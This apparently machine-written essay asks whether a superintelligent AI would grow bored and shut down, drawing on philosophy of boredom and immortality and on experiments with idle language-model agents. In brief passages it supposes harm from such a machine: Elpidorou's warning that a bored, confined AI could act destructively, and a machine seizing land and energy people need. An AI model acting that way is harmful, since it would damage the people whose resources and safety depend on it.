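# Would a Superintelligent AI Grow Bored Once No Challenges Remain?

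## The boredom argument and the reply from unpredictability

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else would not qualify. Most writing on superintelligence is about what such a machine might do to people. A smaller and far less formal discussion is about whether it would grow bored and stop doing anything once it had solved every problem it could find.

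The blogger James Wallace Harris took up this question in *How Quickly Will Superintelligences Get Bored?* (2015), after reading Bostrom's book. He thought a machine two to ten times as intelligent as a human might still have something like human curiosity, and might build better telescopes and particle accelerators to satisfy it. At around ten or 25 times human intelligence, he guessed, the machine would understand the scientific nature of reality and get bored. To escape boredom, it might travel to other universes, or become an artist and make something as different from present nature as biology is from chemistry. But if reality itself has limits, he thought, the machine might either sit and contemplate it or shut itself off.

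The figures are guesses, and nobody has a scale that could show one mind to be 25 times as intelligent as another. The evidence that intelligence has limits is also weak. Harris observed that everything in the universe seems to have a limit and inferred that intelligence probably does too. He also asked how much in *Star Trek* and *Star Wars* is really new, but any lack of novelty there may reflect the screenwriters' imagination more than a limit in the universe.

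A more serious difficulty is that Harris blamed human destructiveness on biological imperatives and hoped that machines without them would not be evil, but boredom could easily be one of those imperatives. A machine that lacks greed because evolution never shaped it might well lack boredom for the same reason. Some of his readers saw this, and none of them appealed to chance. One commented that machines would probably turn their emotions on and off at will, and another that an AI could reprogram itself to avoid boredom. A third recalled AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, which gets bored and spends some of its time torturing people.

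Three years later, a member of an online philosophy forum, schopenhauer1 (2018), described in *Artificial Intelligence, Will, and Existence* a podcast on which Joe Rogan interviewed the physicist Sean Carroll. By this account, the two men discussed AI that builds better AI until it has godlike powers, and then the idea that at a certain level of growth the robots would get bored and shut themselves off. This is probably the episode that JRE Library's *#1151* (2018) dates to 1 August 2018, the day before the forum post. The post only paraphrases the conversation and doesn't make clear which of the two raised the idea or whether Carroll believed it, so it would be a mistake to call the argument his. In a question to Carroll's own podcast, Mindscape (2026), a listener instead credits him with the view that present AI systems don't get bored or tired, and that this is one reason to think they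 probably aren't conscious.

The forum post contains a second argument, which is easy to confuse with the one from the podcast. The nineteenth-century philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer held that living things strive without any ultimate reason. schopenhauer1 argued that an AI would lack this striving and so would see no point in maintaining itself. Both arguments end with the machine switched off, but they can hardly both be true of the same machine. Being bored means wanting something to engage with and not finding it, so a machine with no wants could not be bored. It is also unclear why such a machine would switch itself off, since that too requires a motive. Other forum members raised related objections. Relativist replied that deliberation is goal-driven, so intelligence and will cannot be separated. Akanthinos pointed out that programmers can write goals and motivation in code, and that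 a thing which merely holds complete information is more like a library than an intelligence.

### The three premises

Without the Schopenhauer, the boredom argument comes down to three premises. Neither writer numbered them.

1. The capacity premise: a superintelligence is the kind of mind that can be bored.
2. The exhaustion premise: it would eventually have no challenges left.
3. The withdrawal premise: once bored, it would lose interest and become inactive or shut itself down.

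If all three hold, a superintelligence eventually stops acting. The argument also relies on the unstated assumption that a mind that can be bored will get bored once it has no challenges left, which is plausible but not certain. Forgottenticket, a participant in the forum thread, mentioned being content to sit in silence or sunbathe for hours.

Harris assumed the capacity premise and argued mainly for exhaustion. He wavered on withdrawal, first asking whether such a vast intelligence might contemplate or shut itself off, but then suggesting near the end of the essay that superintelligences will do things nobody can now imagine when they "get creative". A bored machine that took up art would not have withdrawn, and Ellison's AM did not withdraw either.

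The word "challenge" in the exhaustion premise can be confused with "problem" and "task". A problem is a question whose answer the agent does not yet know, such as what is killing the fish in a lake. A task is work the agent has yet to do, and it may involve no problem. Washing dishes is a task even for someone who knows how to do it. A challenge is a problem or task that is hard for the agent and in which skill and effort affect the result. Noughts and crosses, for example, is a challenge for a five-year-old but for very few adults.

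Challenges can therefore run out in more than one way. An agent may run out of problems to solve, which is roughly what Harris had in mind when he imagined a machine that comprehends the universe. Or it may become so able that plenty of problems remain but none is difficult for it. Tasks can remain in either case, since a machine that understood all of physics would still have to keep its power supply running.

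### What the machine is after

Whether an agent loses anything when its challenges run out depends on its goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. A woman who buys a train ticket to visit her brother wants the ticket only as a means to the visit, so she would have no use for it if a friend offered her a lift. A chess enthusiast wants a hard game for its own sake, but an engineer who wants a bridge would be glad if bridges were easy to build. The boredom argument is strongest for a machine that values difficulty as the chess enthusiast does. A machine that solves problems only to get something else would lose nothing by running out of them, provided it could still get what it wanted.

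Theorists often write an agent's final goals as a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how well they satisfy those goals. *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives a familiar kind of example: an AI that tries to make as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. Its utility function could award one point per cube and nothing for novelty or difficulty, so that a world with a thousand cubes scores higher than a world with 999.

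*If Anyone Builds It* describes as common the objection that an AI would eventually get bored of cubes. It replies that the AI is not human and by default will not have the capacity for boredom, and that if it did, it would not be bored by the same things as humans. This is reasonable as a claim about all possible minds, since nothing in the idea of intelligence guarantees a taste for fun. But whether it holds for the machines people will actually build depends on how those machines come to have their motives, which the brief reply does not settle.

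The cube objection differs slightly from Harris's worry. His machine has nothing left to find out, whereas the cube-maker has an endless supply of identical work. The cube-maker has tasks without challenges, as those terms are used above. If monotony can bore a machine, it could get bored before it has understood the universe.

### The reply from unpredictability

People who doubt that a superintelligence would ever stop often answer that nature and chance will always leave it something to do. This unpredictability reply has three steps.

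1. No mind, however intelligent, can predict certain natural events.
2. What a mind cannot predict leaves it a challenge.
3. A mind that still has a challenge does not get bored.

No author seems to have published the three steps of this reply together as an answer to the boredom argument, and it is unknown who first gave it. The version here is a reconstruction from informal discussion and from writers who considered only one part of it, usually while arguing about something else.

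The claim about prediction has the best published support. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* starts from thermal noise and quantum effects, which introduce uncertainty at very small scales. In a chaotic system, where tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, that uncertainty eventually reaches the scale of everyday objects. A better forecaster can reduce some sources of error and predict a little further ahead, but it cannot reduce others, even with arbitrarily high intelligence. Drawing any conclusion about boredom from these limits on knowledge requires a further argument.

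The Conversation's *Will AI take over?* considers a quite different conclusion from the same starting point, that a growing intelligence would eventually be unable to improve its predictions and so could not become more intelligent. The article calls this comforting and then offers an alternative. But if the machine's progress would stop at what it cannot predict, the second step of the reply has to show that unpredictability is still a challenge. A fair coin is unpredictable, but few people would call guessing it a difficult game, because skill and effort make no difference to the score.

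The closest precursor to the reply is the physicist Freeman Dyson's 1988 "principle of maximum diversity". As *Freeman Dyson's Disturbing Scientific Theology* reproduces it, the principle holds that when things are dull, something always turns up to challenge us. Dyson was writing about life in general, and his examples include comet impacts, ice ages and plagues. The science writer John Horgan came closer to the case of a machine in Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?*, where he asked what a single cosmic computer would do to pass the time. He preferred Dyson's view that it would seek knowledge forever, which Dyson based partly on a theorem of mathematical logic.

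That is a claim about inexhaustibility, which differs from a claim about chance, though people conflate the two in conversation. Admirers of the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch like to say both that reality is unpredictable and that every solved problem brings new ones without end. In schopenhauer1's thread, Forgottenticket made only the second claim, that opening one door may open a thousand others, as has happened in science so far. Neither claim implies the other. Chess involves no dice and has supplied problems for centuries, while a universe of nothing but coin tosses would be unpredictable forever and supply very little to think about. Someone can use either claim to deny the exhaustion premise, and refuting one does not refute the other. Forgottenticket also gave a third, separate reason, which is that machines have material limits and so could not accomplish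 everything even if the list of things to do were finite.

### What the reply leaves standing

People who give the unpredictability reply deny only the exhaustion premise. They more or less concede the capacity premise, since a machine that could not be bored would not need nature to keep it occupied. They also leave the withdrawal premise undisputed, because they give no reason to think that the machine would carry on if it ran out of challenges.

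The reply from unpredictability defeats the boredom argument as stated if it shows that at least one challenge will always remain, because the exhaustion premise says that none will. A defender of the argument can then adopt the weaker premise that the remaining challenges would be too few or too trivial to hold the machine's interest. The existence of unpredictable events is a much weaker objection to this version.

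To show that a superintelligence would never be bored, the reply needs its third step, that a mind with challenges stays interested. This does not follow from the boredom argument, which assumes that a mind without challenges gets bored. A student can be bored throughout an exam full of questions she cannot yet answer. Even a machine that is never bored might stop for some other reason, such as having achieved its final goal.

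### Why it matters

The prospect of boredom is a weak reason to fear a superintelligence less, even if all three premises are true. Some people take comfort in the idea that a machine might tire of its project and switch itself off, which would end the danger. This idea is behind the titanium-cube objection and fits the hopeful tone of Harris's essay. But on Harris's own account, the machine would first have a long active period, in which it may want bigger telescopes and accelerators. Those take land, metal and energy that people might be using, and the argument doesn't cover how the machine would behave in that period.

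Others are more worried about a bored machine. The philosopher Andreas Elpidorou warned in Scientific American (*What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?*, 2020) that confining an advanced AI without engaging it could lead to harmful behaviour. On this view, the withdrawal premise is the dangerous one to get wrong, and a steady supply of challenges would be a safety measure.

A machine that cannot be bored at all raises a further worry. In his essay *In Praise of Boredom*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, listed boredom with sympathy and consciousness as three things whose loss would eliminate most of the expected value of the future. The cube-maker is an example of what he had in mind, since it would keep making identical cubes until the titanium ran out.

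## What boredom is, and whether a superintelligence would have it

The capacity premise, that a superintelligence can be bored, is hard to test because psychologists disagree about what boredom is. Cynthia Fisher described it as an unpleasant, passing state in which a person has little interest in anything and struggles to concentrate on what she is doing. Robert Plutchik considered it a mild form of disgust.

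Many accounts of boredom center on attention. A person may be bored because she can't do what she wants, because she has to do something she doesn't want to do, or because she can't keep her mind on what she is doing for some other reason. People who are easily bored also tend to have lapses of attention. Difficulty is a poor guide to boredom, since pupils get bored both in lessons that are too easy and in lessons they can't follow. Running out of challenges is therefore at most one cause of boredom among several. Perhaps only minds that can attend to just one or two things at a time get bored. A machine that could follow thousands of things at once might seldom be stuck with only something dull to attend to, although nobody knows how a superintelligence would divide its attention.

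### Felt boredom, functional boredom and apathy

A robot vacuum cleaner that keeps crossing a clean floor collects no dust and so gets no reward, but there is no reason to call it bored. Suppose the manufacturer now programs it to go to another room when the dust collected per minute falls below a threshold. The cleaner then has functional boredom, a mechanism that detects an unrewarding situation and pushes the agent to change it. A man who has to sweep the same clean floor all afternoon will probably also experience "felt boredom", the unpleasant experience of wanting engagement and not finding it.

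These can occur separately in people too. Someone waiting for a delayed train may be thoroughly bored and stay where she is, while someone else on the platform may be getting nothing out of the wait and not mind.

Psychologists distinguish apathy from boredom. A bored person wants something to do and dislikes not having it, whereas an apathetic person has stopped wanting. The last premise of the boredom argument describes a machine that loses interest and becomes inactive, which sounds more like apathy. Bored people do sometimes become lethargic, but anyone who uses the argument has to explain why a machine that badly wanted something to do would stop wanting it.

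### Elpidorou's case for bored machines

Elpidorou, who warned about confining an unoccupied AI, argues in detail for something like the capacity premise. He argues that smarter and more autonomous machines are likely to have boredom, and that this should worry us because of what bored people do.

The first claim rests on Elpidorou's theory that boredom is a function, something an agent does when its situation is unsatisfactory. It alerts the agent that the situation does not meet its expectations for engagement, then moves the agent to look for something else. If boredom is just this function, any machine that performs it is bored, whatever the machine is made of.

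He then argues that autonomous learners need the function. Without it, an agent might amuse itself endlessly with one stimulus, learn the same fact over and over, or sit idle with no plan for change. AI researchers have tried to write boredom modules for this reason, and some have argued that autonomous learning may require one. A machine with such a module would inevitably face boring situations at times.

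To support the second claim, Elpidorou lists things people have done out of boredom, including setting forests on fire, stealing a tank, giving themselves electric shocks and committing mass murder. He thinks an advanced AI's demands for engagement would grow quickly, while its opportunities might not. He argues that it would be foolish to ignore the possibility that future machines will be bored, though he does not claim this is certain.

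Whether the two claims fit together depends on how much the function includes. If it includes only noticing that a situation falls short and changing it, an autonomous learner plausibly needs it, but the modified vacuum cleaner also has it, and nobody expects the cleaner to cause harm. The evidence about fires and tanks becomes relevant if the function includes more of what happens in people, such as wandering attention and a discomfort so strong that they prefer an electric shock. But nothing about learning shows that a machine needs all that, so Elpidorou's evidence of harm comes from creatures with a fuller kind of boredom than his argument supports for machines.

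He could answer that the function will get thicker as machines become more capable, because they will expect more from their surroundings. That is possible, but a machine expects engagement only if its builders or its training made it want engagement, and greater ability does not obviously create that desire. The human evidence is also less alarming than the list suggests, since most bored people do nothing more harmful than look at their phones.

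Even if Elpidorou is right, his account gives little support to the boredom argument as a whole. On his theory, boredom is supposed to prevent idleness, among other failures. A bored superintelligence would therefore have a motive to find something else to do, and a machine that couldn't get bored would be the most likely to sit idle.

### Exploring without being bored

Any agent has to divide its effort between exploring, which means looking for better options, and exploiting, which means using the best one it has found. An agent that never explores will miss better options. Boredom makes humans explore, but *In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, January 2009) argues that an ideal agent could explore in other ways, so an intelligent agent would not necessarily need anything like boredom.

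A small example with two levers shows how. Lever A gives 6 points on every pull, and the agent knows this. Lever B also gives a fixed number of points on every pull, but the agent does not know the number. It thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the number is 10 and a three-in-four chance that it is 0. The agent's only goal is to get as many points as possible.

The first pull of B brings 2.5 points on average, so it costs 3.5 points compared with pulling A. In return, the agent finds out which lever is better. If B pays 10, the agent gains 4 extra points on every pull after the first. With N pulls in total, the average value of the information is

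¼ × 4 × (N − 1) = N − 1 points.

An agent with four pulls would give up 3.5 points for information worth 3, so it should not try B. With five pulls, the information is worth 4 points, so the agent should try B once. With a hundred pulls, the information is worth 99 points, so the agent should clearly try B.

After that one pull there is nothing left to learn. If B gave no reward, the agent goes back to A and pulls it 99 more times, and it would do the same if it had 99 million pulls left. It explored because the information was worth the reward it might give up, and it stopped when that was no longer true, without needing to find lever A tedious.

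Real payoffs are usually noisy, but the agent can still have reason to stop testing B. Suppose B now pays 10 points on either 80 per cent of pulls (generous) or 20 per cent (stingy), and the agent starts with a one-in-four chance that B is generous. Each losing pull is four times as likely if B is stingy, so three losses in a row lower the odds that B is generous from 1:3 to 1:192, a probability of about half a per cent. A generous B would beat A by an average of 2 points per pull. With a hundred pulls left, knowing for certain which kind B is would therefore be worth about one point, while another test would earn almost four points less than pulling A, on average. The agent returns to A for good, though it might be wrong about B and never find out. If the payoffs could change over time, it would have a reason to check B again now and then, but only to earn more points.

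An agent with a built-in dislike of repetition behaves differently. Suppose lever A gives 6 points per pull, lever B gives none, and the agent knows this. Its dislike of repetition subtracts a tenth of a point from the value of a pull for each time in a row it has already pulled the same lever. Its best long-run policy is to pull A ten times, pull B once, and start again. In every eleven pulls it collects 60 points from the levers when it could have collected 66, and it learns nothing from pulling B. It gives up those 6 points because variety is one of its final goals.

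The second agent is much closer to what the boredom argument requires, though nothing in the example shows that it feels anything. The two agents are equally intelligent but have different goals.

One complication favours the capacity premise. Outside small examples, no agent can calculate exactly what a piece of information is worth, so engineers use rules of thumb. Some of these reward a machine for meeting something new, a technique known as artificial curiosity. A machine could keep following such a rule after it stopped being useful. Yudkowsky thinks that evolution favoured boredom because it made our ancestors explore, and that we now want novelty for its own sake. Training could do the same to a machine, but it doesn't have to, and a machine that understood its own rule of thumb might find a better way to explore.

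### Which repetitions are boring

Saying that a mind dislikes repetition leaves open what it counts as repetition. Yudkowsky pointed out that people do not get bored with breathing, although they repeat the same motion for decades. They do get bored with playing one level of a video game repeatedly, and changing the colour of a few pixels each time would not help. He suggested that an activity is boring if it teaches us no new insights, unless it is too basic to vary, like breathing, or so general that it leaves room for endless variety, like thinking. People look for novelty in the activities between these two extremes.

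A machine that understands itself very well might get bored before it runs out of problems. Yudkowsky imagined a conscious chess program that enjoys every game because the opponents and positions are always different. One day it gains access to its own code and sees that it has been running the same position evaluator and sorting routine all along, and now every game seems the same. A superintelligence might likewise come to see every problem as one more case of applying its intelligence. Yudkowsky called this a "cute little nightmare" but did not think it was the most likely outcome. He knows a lot about how learning works and has not become bored with learning. A mind that could edit itself might also keep itself from being bored by repetition in its own algorithms, as people are not bored by breathing.

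In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether this account described human boredom or only Yudkowsky's, since plenty of people seem happy to keep winning in the same way year after year. They may want a new car every year, but he thought they wanted it to show status and didn't expect to learn anything from it. One commenter replied by asking whether these people eat the same food every day or watch the same film on every trip to the cinema, and suggested that their lives look repetitive only from a distance. Another divided gamers into those who can enjoy *Mario Kart* thousands of times and those who must have the new *Final Fantasy*.

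The reply and Hanson both have a point. Even if nobody could bear a completely static life, people of similar intelligence differ in how much novelty they want and in what counts as novel to them. If the taste for novelty varies this much within one species, there is little reason to expect every superintelligence to share a particular version of it, and an alien might be satisfied by the slightly different pixels.

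### The orthogonality thesis

The general principle behind this is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states that intelligence and final goals can vary independently across possible artificial minds, so more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He adds that there are some caveats. One fairly obvious limit is that a very simple mind could not have a goal it was unable to represent. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. He argues this first for theoretical models too impractical to build, and then for physically possible machines.

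If the orthogonality thesis is true, becoming more intelligent does not by itself give a mind a taste for novelty. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares rely on this principle in their reply to the titanium-cube objection. A mind that chooses actions only by whether they lead to more cubes is not mistaken about how to have fun, because it isn't trying to have fun. But *If Anyone Builds It* goes further and calls it "vanishingly unlikely" that AI will care about fun. The orthogonality thesis cannot support that claim, because it allows a superintelligence that craves novelty just as it allows one that makes cubes.

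The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised much the same difficulty in a written exchange in April 2012. He conceded that the orthogonality thesis might be true, but asked who cares what is possible "in principle". He thought a superintelligence was very unlikely to have the goal in one of Bostrom's examples, calculating the decimals of pi, because that is a simple operation that doesn't require superintelligence. If someone built such a machine and connected it to the real world, he expected it to lose that goal and end up with a "less idiotic" one.

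One reader replied that people have found many things to do with pi, such as proving theorems about it, inventing faster ways to compute it, building supercomputers to compute it and celebrating Pi Day. The reader concluded that anyone arguing that an AI would surely get bored should pick a different example. Another participant called this a straw man because Goertzel had not mentioned boredom. The objection is right about that. Goertzel predicted that something would subvert the machine's goal, which could happen even if the machine never got bored.

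The pi enthusiasts are also a weaker example than they seem. They mostly enjoy the variety, a new proof one year and a new algorithm the next, so they show that pi can satisfy a human appetite for novelty. Bostrom's machine doesn't need that appetite and could print digits by the same method forever, as the cube-maker makes cubes. A third participant in the exchange thought the whole dispute was a distraction, because the machine would be just as dangerous whether or not humans found its goal interesting.

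Another commenter gave the best defence of Goertzel, arguing that he was right about one kind of machine, a learning system that picks up its goals in training and uses human culture as its foundation. Such a system might also pick up the human idea of a stupid goal. Systems like this were a special case in 2012, but today's leading language models are much closer to them than to a cube-maker with a hand-written utility function, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including a great deal about boredom.

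The capacity premise therefore does not hold for every possible superintelligence, but it may hold for one that people build, particularly if they build it from human culture. Present models are the closest thing to a superintelligence available for study, and several researchers have looked at what these models do when they have no task.

### What language models do without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all released in 2025. Each ran as an agent, with software that called the model repeatedly and let it use tools. Szeider told each model that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. It could save notes to memory and write to a human operator, who replied but normally did not start a conversation. Whenever the model finished a response, the software started it again with its last message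 as a note to itself. Szeider ran each model three times, for a total of 18 runs of ten cycles each.

No run ended with the agent idle. In seven runs, including all six with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, the agent gave itself a project. One o3 agent read up on ant colonies, invented a search method in which simulated ants leave warning scents as well as attractive ones, wrote code for it, and found four bugs by tracing through the code without running it. In another seven runs, including all three with Claude Opus 4.1, the agent philosophised about its own nature. In the remaining four, it experimented on itself. A Gemini agent wrongly predicted its own first action in the next cycle.

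The set-up made idleness difficult, so this is weaker evidence against the boredom argument than it looks. The instructions described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose proactively what to explore. The agent also could not stop for good, because the software always restarted it. Szeider's system included a small element of functional boredom outside the model. When an agent's reflections became too similar from one cycle to the next, the software issued a warning. The warning rarely appeared within ten cycles, but in much longer runs it could make an agent look more restless than it is.

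Anthropic instead connected two copies of the same model. Its system card for Claude Opus 4, a technical report from May 2025, describes open-ended conversations that began with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of them, the two copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or messages of empty space. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends to drift into from many starting points. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

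In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who set up such conversations recalled that they differed in flavour but followed the same path from philosophy through gratitude to something like bliss. An agent with a working boredom alarm should have broken out of this pattern, but these copies mostly settled into it. Sending thousands of identical spirals is close to what Elpidorou predicts for an agent that lacks boredom.

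When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation whenever they liked, they usually did so after about seven turns. They typically ended it naturally, with much gratitude, before reaching the repetitive stage. They may have left because the conversation was complete, as people do at the end of a friendly phone call, rather than to withdraw from it.

In a separate experiment, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 choose between pairs of tasks. The model preferred open-ended tasks, such as "Do anything you like", to prescribed ones, and it ranked 90 per cent of the tasks with positive or ambiguous effects above doing nothing. Its strongest preference by far was against causing harm. It also tended to favour easier tasks, which does not fit the picture of a mind that needs challenges and would suffer when they ran out, though this preference was weak.

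Later work shows that the drift into bliss depends on the model. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran 60-message conversations between copies of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family reached the spiritual stage in the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the seven, was also used to classify which stage each conversation had reached, so the stage boundaries depend partly on its classifications.

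Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave eight models a psychological questionnaire about what the world is like. One of its four scales, called Enticing, measures whether the respondent finds the world worth exploring or dull. The models scored a little below the average of 5,171 human adults on this scale, but it was every model's highest score of the four. Six of the models also answered after an aimless sixty-message conversation with a copy of themselves, and on average they rated the world more enticing than before. If the conversation had bored them, their ratings would probably have fallen, at least if they react as people do. However, a questionnaire written for humans probably doesn't measure the same thing in a language model.

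In the longest of these experiments, *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 each spent thirty hours on their own simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The software reset the islands every hour, but the agents kept their notes. They built towers, climbed hills and invented forms of basketball and bowling. One drew a figure on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions, each time checking its notes to pick a shape it had not yet made. The agents also rested. After building a spiral galaxy out of blocks, one wrote that it was resting at the galaxy's edge and answered each of the software's next prompts with a single full stop.

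Drawing a new shape every hour looks a lot like functional boredom, and is the clearest sign of it in any of these experiments. But the agents had read a file at the start that included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily," so they may have been acting out that description. To see how much the behaviour depended on the file, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without it and with a shorter prompt. The software still prompted these agents to continue whenever they stopped, so they could never rest permanently.

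The island runs also included models of different ability, and comparing them bears more directly on superintelligence. Another language model scored the first ten hours of each run for signs of play, such as self-made rules and repetition with variation. Agents built on Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as agents built on Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, with Sonnet 4.5 in between. Within this family, the more capable models found more to do with the same few objects. Three models are far too few to establish a trend, and we can't tell whether one would continue beyond human ability.

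### Why this does not show felt boredom

None of these experiments could show that a model feels bored, even if the model said it was. Language models learn to continue human text, which includes many complaints of boredom, so a model can produce one whether or not it feels anything. Szeider thinks training on human writing is the most plausible explanation for the introspective talk in his runs, and he does not claim that the agents are conscious.

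Asking the models directly does not help much. Szeider had all six models rate the 18 runs on a ten-point scale from no experience to full human-like consciousness. Some runs received ratings from 1 to 9 depending on which model rated them, and the correlation between raters was only 0.23. GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 gave their own runs a 1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 gave theirs an average of 8.3. If these self-ratings describe anything, at least some of them must be badly wrong.

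In interviews with Eleos AI Research, an outside group that Anthropic invited to assess it, Claude Opus 4 speculated that "repetitive low-value tasks", among other things, might harm its welfare. But small changes in the questions could make the same model insist that it was a person or dismiss the idea that it had any welfare. Anthropic also warns that it trained the model to be helpful, not to report its internal states accurately.

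Newer models have the same problem. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, observes that Claude Opus 4.7, the model on the island, answers questions about its welfare as if it had been trained how to answer them. If so, a calm reply is no more informative than a complaint. The same caution applies to Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model. *Section 5*, an online summary of the welfare chapter in its system card, describes it as probably the most psychologically settled model Anthropic has trained. But a model could seem settled whether it felt bored, felt content or felt nothing at all.

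The summary also describes an approach that relies less on a model's statements. Anthropic's researchers looked inside the network for patterns of activity associated with particular emotions and checked when they became active, for example during apparent distress. Researchers could similarly look for a pattern associated with boredom. If it grew stronger as a task became repetitive and faded when the task changed, that would be reasonable evidence of a boredom mechanism. They could also test behaviour by offering a model a choice between a repetitive task that earns more reward and a varied one that earns less and teaches it nothing useful. A model that gave up reward for variety, without being instructed to be curious, would resemble the second lever-puller. Neither test would settle whether the model felt anything, because researchers could find such a mechanism without knowing whether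 any experience accompanies it.

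## Whether an endless life must become tedious

A mind that can be bored may never be bored for long. The boredom argument works only if a superintelligence would reach a point after which nothing interests it. Philosophers have argued for half a century over whether this would happen to a human who lived forever.

Schopenhauer had a simpler version of the idea. Farsight's *Bored of the Future?* notes that he called pain and boredom the two enemies of human happiness. In *The World as Will and Representation* he compared life to a pendulum that swings between them. People suffer while they lack what they want, and soon after they get it they are bored. A man who has saved for years to buy a boat may be bored with it by the second summer. But then he starts to want a bigger boat, or a garden, and nothing in Schopenhauer's picture suggests that his boredom will be permanent. It would be permanent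 only if something stopped him from acquiring new desires.

### Williams's argument

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a person's own character would eventually make an endless life tedious. His 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case" takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek about a woman whose father gave her an elixir of life. By Williams's reckoning she is 342, having stopped aging at 42. She refuses to take the elixir again, and dies. Williams calls her bored, but her indifference and coldness sound more like apathy.

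Williams did not think EM was merely unlucky or gloomy. His argument has four steps.

1. Some desires, which he called categorical, give a person a reason to go on living.
2. A person's character limits which categorical desires she can have.
3. If she lived forever with the same character, she would eventually satisfy those desires or tire of them, and her life would become tedious.
4. If her character changed enough to give her new ones, that future would not appeal to the person she is now, and might not even be hers.

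He concluded that no endless life is desirable for beings like us.

Many desires are not categorical. Someone who expects to be alive next week may want a dentist to fix her tooth by then, but that desire gives her no reason to be alive next week. Wanting to see her daughter grow up does. An example illustrates the last step. Imagine that a keen mountaineer with no interest in porcelain is offered an extra thousand years if he spends them as a passionate porcelain collector. The collector might be perfectly happy, but the mountaineer could reasonably doubt that this would do him any good.

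For ordinary lifetimes, this is also the argument's weakest point. Most twenty-year-olds want to live to eighty, although they know they will care about different things by then. They seem to accept gradual change as long as each stage grows out of the one before. Williams's defenders can reply that this continuity reassures people only over short periods, and that nobody has any idea what would connect them to their future self ten thousand years from now.

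### Pleasures that come back

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer attacked the third step in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994). He distinguished pleasures that exhaust themselves from pleasures that people can repeat. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that she can has no reason to climb it again for that purpose. But she can keep enjoying good food, music and sex if she leaves enough time between repetitions.

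An endless life doesn't need an endless variety of pleasures if each one recovers completely between repeats. If each pleasure fills a day and is as good as ever after thirty days off, thirty-one of them, taken in turn, would be enough forever. A million day-long pleasures that each work only once would last about 2,700 years.

Suppose instead that pleasures do not fully recover between repetitions. If someone rotates through thirty-one pleasures, one a day, and each is 1 per cent weaker every time it comes round, the pleasures will be half as strong after about six years. The total enjoyment they give, even over an endless life, will never exceed that of a hundred rounds at full strength. Fischer's argument requires the decline to level off eventually, while Williams's defenders need it to continue. Ordinary lives are too short to show which is right, although some people in their eighties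 still look forward to breakfast, which gives Fischer some support.

It is also doubtful that the desire for breakfast is categorical, since a person may want good meals only on the assumption that she will be alive, just as she wants the tooth fixed. According to a commentary from the podcast Mortality Matters, Ben Bradley and Kris McDaniel use this difficulty to argue against Williams that no single kind of desire can fill all the roles his argument needs. For example, a desire to go on hearing music might give someone a reason to live without being a deep part of her character, and then it would not run out because of the limits of her character.

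Other critics look for projects that nobody could finish. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works, and mentions love, friendship and self-improvement as other candidates. Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin complain that pessimists picture projects as books in a large but finite library, which an immortal would eventually finish reading. The commentary from Mortality Matters accepts that some projects are unfinishable but argues that Fischer overestimates how many, since true immortals would have time to complete most projects.

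The scientist is the most relevant of these people to a superintelligence, and Williams had considered someone like her. He doubted that endless enquiry would suit everyone, because it has to satisfy the particular person doing it. If she lost herself in it completely, he thought, it would again be unclear in what sense *she* was living forever. This is a reasonable worry about EM, who was a singer, but a weak one about someone who already cares about physics more than anything else. Whether physics would run out of problems is a separate question.

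### From repetition to permanent boredom

Even if every activity eventually became stale, a further step would be needed to show that an immortal would end up in EM's condition. Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009) resist that step in *Immortality without boredom* by distinguishing situational boredom from habitual boredom. Situational boredom is a reaction to particular circumstances, such as a long lecture. Habitual boredom is a lack of interest that persists across situations. Williams's argument requires habitual boredom, because an immortal with only situational boredom could escape it by leaving the situation.

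Bortolotti and Nagasawa argue that a psychologically realistic account of how boredom forms does not make it inevitable in an immortal life. Repetition can make an activity dull, but enough of it need not make a person bored with everything. Some people are habitually bored at nineteen, when they have repeated very little, and others are not at ninety. This evidence undermines Williams's claim that boredom is necessary, but it does not show that immortals would escape it, because psychologists have never studied anyone over about 120.

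Another common objection is that Williams demands more of an immortal life than anyone demands of a mortal one, since plenty of good lives include a tedious decade. A. G. Gorman interprets the argument in a way that avoids this double standard, but concludes that even the best version supports only a weaker thesis, that some people with special psychological features might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. This still counts against a human taking the elixir, but it matters less to an engineer building an AI, who may be able to choose its psychological features.

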